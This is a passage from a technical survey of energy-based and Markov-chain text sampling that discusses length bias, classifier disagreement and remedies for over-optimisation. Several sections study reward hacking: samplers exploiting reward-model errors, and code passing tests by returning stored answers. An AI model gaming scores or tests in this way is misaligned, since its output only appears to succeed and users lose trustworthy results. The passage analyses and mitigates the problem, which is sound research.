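- **Correcting learners' English.** On GLEU, which compares corrections with human ones, CGMH scored 45.5 without any training on corrected sentences. A translation system trained on 2.3 million pairs scored 44.9, and the best trained system 54.0. One correction turned "In the world oil price very high right now" into "In the world, oil prices are very high right now", which needs the extra word "are".
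- **Paraphrasing questions.** The BLEU score against human paraphrases was 20.9, compared with 22.8 for a network trained on 100,000 pairs and 20.2 for one trained on 50,000. But copying the question unchanged scored 30.5, and CGMH's paraphrases stayed closer to the source than the trained networks' did.

Fixed length is therefore a limitation of samplers that only replace tokens. The experiments are weaker evidence that CGMH samples from its target distribution, because the program kept the sentence with the lowest perplexity in the keyword task, and in error correction it rejected some improbable sentences that the Metropolis-Hastings rule would have allowed.

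The acceptance rates also suggest that the chains had not converged. On the paraphrasing task, the chain accepted 8 to 11% of insertions but 3 to 5% of deletions. Once a chain has converged, the average length of its text stays constant, so accepted insertions and deletions must be equally common. CGMH proposes both equally often, so these rates imply that the questions were still growing by about one to three words per 100 steps.

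Like other one-word samplers, CGMH has trouble moving between good sentences that are far apart. When Miao and colleagues started the paraphrasing chain from random words, its output was still unsatisfactory after 100 passes. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) reports that when constraints are combined, one-word edits leave the chain trapped at sentences that violate the constraints, and uses a tree search to find better proposals.

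### Energies that favour long or short text

Mix and Match could use the same moves by inserting a mask token, letting BERT fill it, and applying the insertion ratio. But it would then have to compare the energies of texts of different lengths. Any part of the energy that depends only on length cancels out of every acceptance ratio when the length is fixed, but it no longer cancels when a move changes the length, and it may then determine which moves are accepted.

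Mireshghallah and colleagues give the average BERT energy of the texts that Mix and Match wrote from prompts:

| Length in tokens | Average energy | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −160.4 | −13.4 |
| 20 | −271.0 | −13.6 |
| 50 | −692.3 | −13.8 |

They did not test free lengths, but these averages imply that the text would grow to the maximum length the program allows. Each extra token lowers the energy by about 13.5, which makes the text about 700,000 times as probable. A poor 50-token text with an energy of −10 per token would have a total of −500, far lower than the −160 of a good 12-token text. The chain would therefore accept most insertions and hardly any deletions.

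The direction of this preference depends on an arbitrary offset in BERT's logits. Subtracting 20 from every logit would leave BERT's predictions unchanged, but it would raise the energy per token from −13.5 to 6.5 and so favor short text. The other energy that Goyal and colleagues derived from BERT adds up negative log-probabilities, which can't be below zero, so the empty text has the lowest possible energy, 0.

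The edit term would need replacing too. It compares the two texts position by position, so one word inserted at the beginning would make nearly every later token count as changed.

#### Why likelihood favours short text

For an autoregressive model, the energy −log m(x) cannot fall as the text gets longer, because each new token multiplies the probability by at most 1. In experiments with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), log-probability fell with length on every task, and on one the correlation was close to −1.

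In an extreme case from machine translation, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the most probable German translation of each sentence in a standard English test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty translation. Ordinary search methods rarely returned the empty translation because they failed to find the most probable output. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives an example in which the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1. The correct translation fell below that by its third token, and further tokens could only lower its score.

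Ordinary sampling can still produce text that is long enough. A single short text may be more probable than any single long one, but there are far more long texts, and together they can have most of the probability. Raising the probabilities to a power greater than 1 shifts probability toward the short texts. Suppose a model ends the text with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise writes one of three words, each with probability 0.3. The table compares ordinary sampling with the power distribution for α = 4 and with sampling at the corresponding low temperature.

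| Method | Chance of an empty text | Average number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10% | 9 |
| Power distribution | 98% | 0.02 |
| Low temperature | 0.4% | 243 |

Under the power distribution, each additional word multiplies the total probability of texts of that length by 3 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.02, which favors short texts. Low temperature favors longer texts, because ending the text is less probable than any one of the words at every step, and lowering the temperature makes it even less probable. In real models, the power distribution's bias toward short texts is usually much weaker, because many tokens are nearly certain and barely lower a text's probability, though every uncertain choice still makes a longer answer less probable.

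#### A model that learned to stop early

Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution by rewarding each model for answers to which its original version assigned high probability, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to overly short answers, which they attribute to the power distribution's bias toward short text. The two instruction-tuned models did not collapse, which they attribute to chat training, because it strongly influences how long a model's answers are.

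They argue that sequential Monte Carlo and best-of-N avoid the collapse because they don't converge to the power distribution. The toy model supports this explanation, since these methods draw their candidates at low temperature, which lengthens the text in that model. The collapse itself is less conclusive evidence that short answers hold most of the probability under the target. The training objective penalises a model heavily for writing answers that are improbable under the target, but much less for missing some of the probable ones, so a model can settle on a small part of the target.

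Their best-of-N results also suggest that choosing by total log-probability favours short answers. On MATH500, choosing the Qwen2.5-7B answer with the highest total log-probability gave 62.6% accuracy, slightly less than a single low-temperature answer and 4.6 points less than choosing by average log-probability per token. The gap between total and average was 1.1 points for the instruction-tuned version and zero for Phi-3.5-mini.

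### Controlling the length

Averaging makes a poor energy for sampling, though it works well for choosing among a few finished answers. If E(x) is the average of −log m per token, a text whose tokens typically have probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 at any length, and one whose tokens typically have probability one in a million gets a weight of one in a million. The penalty for improbable tokens no longer grows with length, but the number of nonsense texts does. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nearly all the probability would go to nonsense. Multiplying the average by a large constant can counteract this up to some maximum length, but adding predictable repetition to a text can still improve its average.

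Karan and Du define the power distribution for sequences of a set length. Their definition does not specify how to compare an answer that ends early with a longer one. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fill the positions after an early ending with a special symbol, so that every answer has the same nominal length. This gives a well-defined target up to a maximum length, but the target still favors short answers because the filler does not lower their probability.

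#### Length priors

A length prior sets the share of each length directly. *Model Interpolation with Trans-dimensional Random Field Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2016) uses a separate normalising constant for each length:

p(n, x) = πₙ × exp(−E(x)) / Zₙ

Here πₙ is the probability of length n, taken from sentence lengths in the training data. Any term in the energy that depends only on length now cancels, because it changes exp(−E(x)) and Zₙ by the same factor. *Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation* (2017) combines this length prior with a reference language model, so the energy only has to correct that model's probabilities within each length.

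This target suits a sampler that can't change length. The program can draw n from the prior and then run Mix and Match with n tokens, without computing any Zₙ. If a chain inserts and deletes words instead, the acceptance ratio for an insertion gains the factor

πₙ₊₁ Zₙ / (πₙ Zₙ₊₁)

in which the normalising constants no longer cancel. The 2016 paper estimates their ratios during training, using the fact that the lengths appear in the right proportions only if the estimates are correct.

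The drawback is that the content of a text can no longer affect its length. If the natural modern version of a Shakespearean line has ten tokens and the prior gives that length a probability of 4%, then 96% of outputs will have a different length. A prior estimated from similar pairs of sentences could do better, but it would require paired data, which energy-based steering is meant to avoid needing.

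#### Length targets and charges

Another option is to add a penalty such as λ(n − n₀)² to the energy, where n₀ is the wanted length. This keeps a single normalising constant, so insertions and deletions need no new estimates, but the original energy still shifts the result. If each added token lowers the original energy by 13.5, the total energy is lowest at n₀ + 13.5/(2λ), which is about seven tokens too long for λ = 1 and less than one for λ = 10. A very large λ effectively makes the length fixed again.

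A penalty of 13.5 per token would cancel the average gain in Mix and Match's energy, but it would not make all lengths equally common, because the number of good texts also changes with length.

In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) train a model towards the power distribution with sequential Monte Carlo. A candidate answer loses weight at every uncertain token until it finishes, so answers that stop early have an advantage. To remove this advantage, they lower the weight of each finished answer at every step by the average loss of the unfinished ones.

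In a test where all unfinished answers lost weight at the same rate, the weighted average length was 25.9 tokens below the unweighted average without the correction. With the correction, the two averages differed by 0.13 tokens. After training with this correction, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.5% on MATH500 with a single low-temperature answer per problem, up from 70.1% before training.

That model evidently did not collapse, but it is a different model from the one that did, and it was trained with a different method. The advantage of stopping early is a property of the power distribution, so removing it changes the target, even though Potraghloo and colleagues describe it as unrelated to answer quality.

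Discriminators and reward models can also introduce length biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant length biases in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Attempts to correct the bias toward long answers can go too far, so that a reward model scores a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

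## When the energy misjudges the text

A reward model that prefers long answers makes a systematic mistake, and a sampler that follows it faithfully reproduces the mistake. The same is true of any other error in the energy. The general argument has four steps:

1. A faithful sampler produces each text in proportion to exp(−E). If the energy of a bad text is too low by 6, the text appears about 400 times too often.
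2. Discriminators learn from ordinary text, such as reviews written by people, and nobody knows how accurate they are on other text.
3. The sampler visits text unlike the training data. It may start from masks or random tokens, and it tends to keep whatever scores unusually well.
4. A better sampler can therefore produce worse text, because it finds more of the texts that the energy misjudges.

The first step follows from the definition of the target. The second and third depend on the discriminator and the proposal. For example, a proposal that edits one token at a time can produce almost any string, while one that regenerates endings with the frozen model mostly produces fluent text. Even when all the premises hold, the harm depends on how rare the misjudged texts are, how large the error is and how much weight the score has.

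### A mistake on one text in 10,000

Suppose one in 10,000 of a frozen model's texts is worthless but gets a classifier score 6 higher than the rest, which all have the same score. If the score has weight w, the misjudged texts make up this share of the target:

0.0001 × exp(6w) / [ 0.9999 + 0.0001 × exp(6w) ]

At weight 1, the misjudged texts gain an advantage of exp(6), about 403, over other texts, and their share is 4%. At weight 2, the advantage is exp(12), about 163,000, and their share is 94%. Doubling the weight squares the advantage but doesn't change how rare these texts are under the language model.

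A sampler that stops early produces fewer misjudged texts. The table gives the chance of outputting one for best-of-N and for a Metropolis-Hastings chain. The chain starts from an ordinary text, and the frozen model writes each proposal from scratch.

| Texts drawn or steps taken | Best-of-N | Chain, weight 1 | Chain, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
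| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 3.9% | 94% |

At weight 1, the harm levels off at 4% however long the chain runs. At weight 2, the output gets worse until the chain has converged, so a short run can make a bad energy look better than it is. Best-of-N has no fixed target, and its chance of returning a misjudged text approaches 100% as N grows.

### When two classifiers disagree

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how often Mix and Match produced the target sentiment, using both the steering classifier, which was part of the energy, and an outside classifier.

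| Text | Steering classifier | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews rewritten by people | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Reviews rewritten by two trained systems | 84.9%, 84.9% | 79.8%, 80.2% |
| Reviews rewritten by Mix and Match | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| New text by Mix and Match (12, 20, 50 tokens) | 94.3%, 96.3%, 93.8% | 65.1%, 65.9%, 68.6% |
| New text by PPLM (12, 20, 50 tokens) | 71.7%, 74.5%, 73.6% | 58.0%, 57.6%, 60.7% |

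The two classifiers nearly agree on text written by people, but they differ by 25 to 30 percentage points on new text from Mix and Match. PPLM did not use the classifier that steered Mix and Match, yet the two classifiers still differ by 13 to 17 points on its text. Roughly half of Mix and Match's gap may therefore reflect a general disagreement about machine-written text, and the rest is probably due to sampling against one of the classifiers.

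The outside classifier can also be wrong, and no human rated the sentiment of these texts. For example, the classifier accepted most of the reviews revised with the discriminator alone, even though GPT-2 assigned them extremely low probability.

The agency experiments show the same problem with two measures of a different kind. When the energy used a classifier, 96.5% of the revised sentences passed the classifier and 69.0% passed a verb-lexicon test. When the energy counted verbs from the lexicon, 86.0% passed the lexicon test but only 23.1% passed the classifier. With both in the energy, about 90% passed each test. The pass rate on each test was high only when its measure was part of the energy, so a high pass rate on the measure used for steering is weak evidence of success.

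Fluency scores have a similar bias towards the model family that wrote the text, as the comparison between Mix and Match and PPLM showed.

### Choosing the weights

The large weights in Mix and Match can strongly favour one text over another even when the classifier confidently accepts both. Suppose the classifier gives one sentence a 0.9 probability of being favourable and another 0.999. A reader might not be able to tell which is more favourable, but at weight 40, which Mireshghallah and colleagues used for new text, the second sentence becomes 65 times as probable relative to the first as it would otherwise be. At weight 100, which they used for revising reviews, the factor is about 34,000.

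They describe choosing the weights as simple, because more weight on the discriminator gives more of the wanted attribute and more weight on the edit term preserves more of the source. A user can work out from this which way to adjust a weight, but not when a higher score no longer means better text.

Forristal and colleagues chose their weights by hand so that the style and meaning terms were about the same size on average. The weights were 20 for style and 120 for meaning, but they doubled the style weight for formal English because too few sentences changed style at 20. They tuned the weights on the Shakespeare test set, so their results on it may be somewhat better than on new sentences. They also say the method requires accurate energy models.

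For QAlign, which regenerates endings, *Sample, Don't Search* chose a weight at which the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems. This helps the chain mix but, like balancing the sizes of the terms, does not test whether texts with better scores are actually better.

### More computation, worse answers

Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the score goes up but the quality goes down. Many measurements of this come from best-of-N sampling, where the strength of selection is easy to vary.

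In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Among 1,000 answers, the reward model ranked first one that explained each step at length but halved David's laundry instead of Sarah's, so it gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. For another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

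The effect depends heavily on the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used reward models to choose among 8,192 answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini. Compared with unaided answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models but rose by 13.1% with the largest. So a good enough reward model can remain useful even under very strong selection.

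Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good alternative. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the frozen model's ordinary output. Quadrupling N doubles it, and they construct cases in which the harm does grow at this rate. A small average error offers little protection, since ε is only 0.06 in the 1-in-10,000 example, where the error is zero on nearly every text.

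#### QAlign and best-of-N

*Sample, Don't Search* reports a better outcome for a Markov chain method, QAlign. On GSM8K, with a reward model trained for such problems, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign at first, but its error rate then began to rise while QAlign's continued to fall. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-N started to worsen at a smaller budget. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, with 1,024 samples per question from an 8-billion-parameter model.

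| Method | Uses the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by exp(reward/β) | Yes | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | No | 62.3% |
| QAlign | Yes | 67.1% |

This is because QAlign's target stays the same as the chain gets longer, while best-of-N selects more strongly as N grows. If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-N is roughly like sampling from the model's distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β shrinks as N grows. By the paper's formula, increasing N from 100 to 10,000 is like raising the weight on the reward, 1/β, by more than half.

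QAlign takes a vote among the texts in its chain and, for problems with a definite answer, returns the most common answer. Majority voting without a reward model accounts for 8.8 of QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-N, so the remaining 4.8 points are a better estimate of what the chain and the reward model add. Majority voting with a version of the model fine-tuned on the same preference data scored 65.6%, slightly below QAlign.

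The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in school math problems and adds irrelevant clauses. QAlign needed a lot of computation just to match majority voting on these problems. A fixed target limits the damage from extra computation, but the target can still be bad, as the example with weight 2 shows.

#### How the harm grows with the weight

Raising the weight in an energy carries the same risk as raising N. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a model maximises an imperfect reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In the corresponding energy-based target, m(x) × exp(reward/β), a weaker penalty (smaller β) is the same as a larger weight.

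The outcome also depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that weakening the penalty can keep improving the text if errors are light-tailed (very large ones are extremely rare), but with heavy-tailed errors a model can reach arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may not be.

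Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They argue that as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, which would make the best selection strength easy to find. They apply this result to both best-of-N and targets of the form exp(reward/β).

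The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose the only good texts are those between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.2%. Best-of-N then returns a good text 10% of the time for N = 1, 27% for N = 5, 10% for N = 30 and 86% for N = 1,000, so average quality changes direction twice as N grows. The claim holds if a text's quality changes direction at most once as its score rises. This may often be true, but a user would have to check.

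### Selecting less strongly

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight. In the example, halving it from 2 to 1 reduces the share of misjudged texts from 94% to 4%. But this also halves the log-probability advantage of texts that are correctly scored high, so the wanted attribute becomes weaker.

Soft best-of-N applies the same idea to a set of independent texts. It picks each text with probability proportional to exp(λ × score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a score that matched true quality except in the top 5%, where they reversed the relationship. With 50 or more candidates and the best λ, true quality was about 10% higher than with ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found modest gains in robot control. With 75 candidate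 actions, softer selection raised the rate of safely completed tasks from 48.7% to 53.0% in one setting, but no single λ was best for every measure and type of error.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting. It needs a sample of texts with both the ordinary score and a measure of true quality, perhaps from a stronger and slower judge. Such a sample can miss rare errors. In the 1-in-10,000 example, 1,000 texts from the frozen model have only about a 10% chance of including a misjudged one, so weight 2 would usually look safe. Checking the steered output is far more informative, because nearly all of its texts are bad once the chain has converged.

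Huang and colleagues change the shape of the target instead. They replace the exponential with a weight that grows in a straight line:

p(x) = m(x) × max( 0, (r(x) − λ)/β )

Here r is the reward, β sets the strength of selection and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, β = 0.5 corresponds to weight 2. The misjudged texts become 13 times as probable, compared with 163,000 times under the exponential target, and make up 0.13% of the output. Huang and colleagues prove that this target achieves the best possible guarantee in their setting, up to a constant factor, while the exponential target can fall short of it whatever the weight.

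In practice, the improvement was large only with poor reward models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 0.9% with the smallest reward model, whereas best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest, it rose by 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-N. These figures use the best β for each task. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative, because it holds back unusual answers whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. In the example, an excellent text that deserved its extra 6 points would also become only 13 times as probable.

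### Improving the score

A classifier is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.9, and similarly for other values. At weight 1, calibration supports using Bayes' rule to interpret the target distribution. But developers usually check calibration on ordinary text, where texts that the classifier misjudges are too rare to affect the result.

Yu and colleagues lower the score of unfamiliar text. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal states on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 answers.

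| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked best alone, and adding the reward model made results worse. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. The wrong laundry answer lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th. Making the network better at predicting the internal states also made it worse at spotting unfamiliar answers, so lower training error does not reliably mean a better detector.

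The penalty could be another term in an energy. If it lowered the scores of the misjudged texts in the example by 3 points, their share at weight 2 would fall from 94% to 4%. But these experiments only involved choosing among the language model's own answers. A chain of one-token edits can reach far stranger text, some of which might have both a high score and a low penalty.

Ensembles, which combine several discriminators or reward models, help when their members' errors differ. Suppose three classifiers are averaged and only one overrates the misjudged texts, by 6. The average overrates them by 2, and at weight 2 the share of these texts is 0.5%. If all three make the same mistake, averaging changes nothing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a theoretical justification for ensembles, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward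 hacking without eliminating it, because reward models often share errors.

### Exact checks

For some requirements, a program can replace the learned score. A parser can determine exactly whether a text follows a grammar, and a test suite can run generated code. These programs check their property correctly even when the text is strange, but that property may be narrower than what the user wants. Generated code can pass every test by returning stored answers to the tests, and a valid database query can retrieve the wrong data. No exact check exists for politeness or closeness in meaning.

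Another advantage of a yes-or-no check is that all texts that pass keep their relative probabilities under the frozen model. This is also true when the check is an imperfect classifier that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so a text can't gain an advantage by making the classifier unusually confident.

Such a classifier is still unreliable for rare attributes. If one text in 1,000 has the attribute, and the classifier accepts all of those texts and 1% of the rest, about 91% of the accepted texts are mistakes, and a perfect sampler would produce the same share of mistakes.

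### Energies trained for the purpose

Another remedy is to train the energy on the kind of text that the sampler will produce. Deng and colleagues do this in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, where the energy corrects the faults of a frozen language model. They use noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the estimation of a distribution into a classification problem:

1. Collect texts written by people and an equal number written by the frozen model.
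2. Train a network to tell them apart, using 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) as its estimate of the probability that a person wrote x.
3. Multiply the frozen model's distribution by exp(−E(x)).

To see why this works, let h(x) be the probability of a text in human writing. The best possible estimate in step 2 is h(x)/(h(x) + m(x)). Setting it equal to 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) gives exp(−E(x)) = h(x)/m(x), so

m(x) × exp(−E(x)) = h(x)

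With a perfect classifier, the target is exactly the distribution of human writing, and its normalising constant is 1. For example, if the model writes a text three times as often as people do, the classifier should give it a 25% chance of being human. The text's energy is then log 3, or about 1.1, which divides its probability by three.

Deng and colleagues generate text by drawing many samples from the language model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(−E), much as in soft best-of-N. Human raters preferred the results to the language model's ordinary output. But the target is human-like text in general, so steering towards an attribute requires another energy term or training examples with that attribute.

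This training shows the network the frozen model's typical mistakes, but not the rarest ones. In the example, 10,000 texts from the model would include only about one of the misjudged kind, and a million would include about 100. A sampler that follows the new energy may also find errors that were too rare to appear in training.

Developers can label the sampler's output and retrain the energy on it. *Sample, Don't Search* notes that large-scale projects to align language models with human preferences generally repeat this process, so that the reward model is trained on text from the current model. Each round needs new labels and more training, which reduces the advantage of steering with existing classifiers.

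#### Matching stated averages

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, remove the need to choose weights by hand. The user states averages that the output should have, such as half of all generated biographies being about women. Among all distributions with those averages, the method takes the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For a single requirement, it has the form

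p(x) ∝ m(x) × exp( λφ(x) )

where φ(x) is 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. If the original model writes about women 10% of the time, exp(λ) has to be 9, which makes λ about 2.2. With several requirements, the program draws texts from the original model, reweights them and adjusts the values of λ until the averages match.

Khalifa and colleagues then train a new autoregressive model to imitate this distribution. The new model generates text quickly, but it replaces the frozen model and matches the distribution only approximately. A Metropolis-Hastings chain could use the same energy without that training.

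The method matches averages of φ, which may come from an imperfect classifier. If 5% of the biographies that the classifier labels as about women are really about men, that share stays at 5% after the adjustment, because the adjustment raises the probability of every biography with that label by the same factor.
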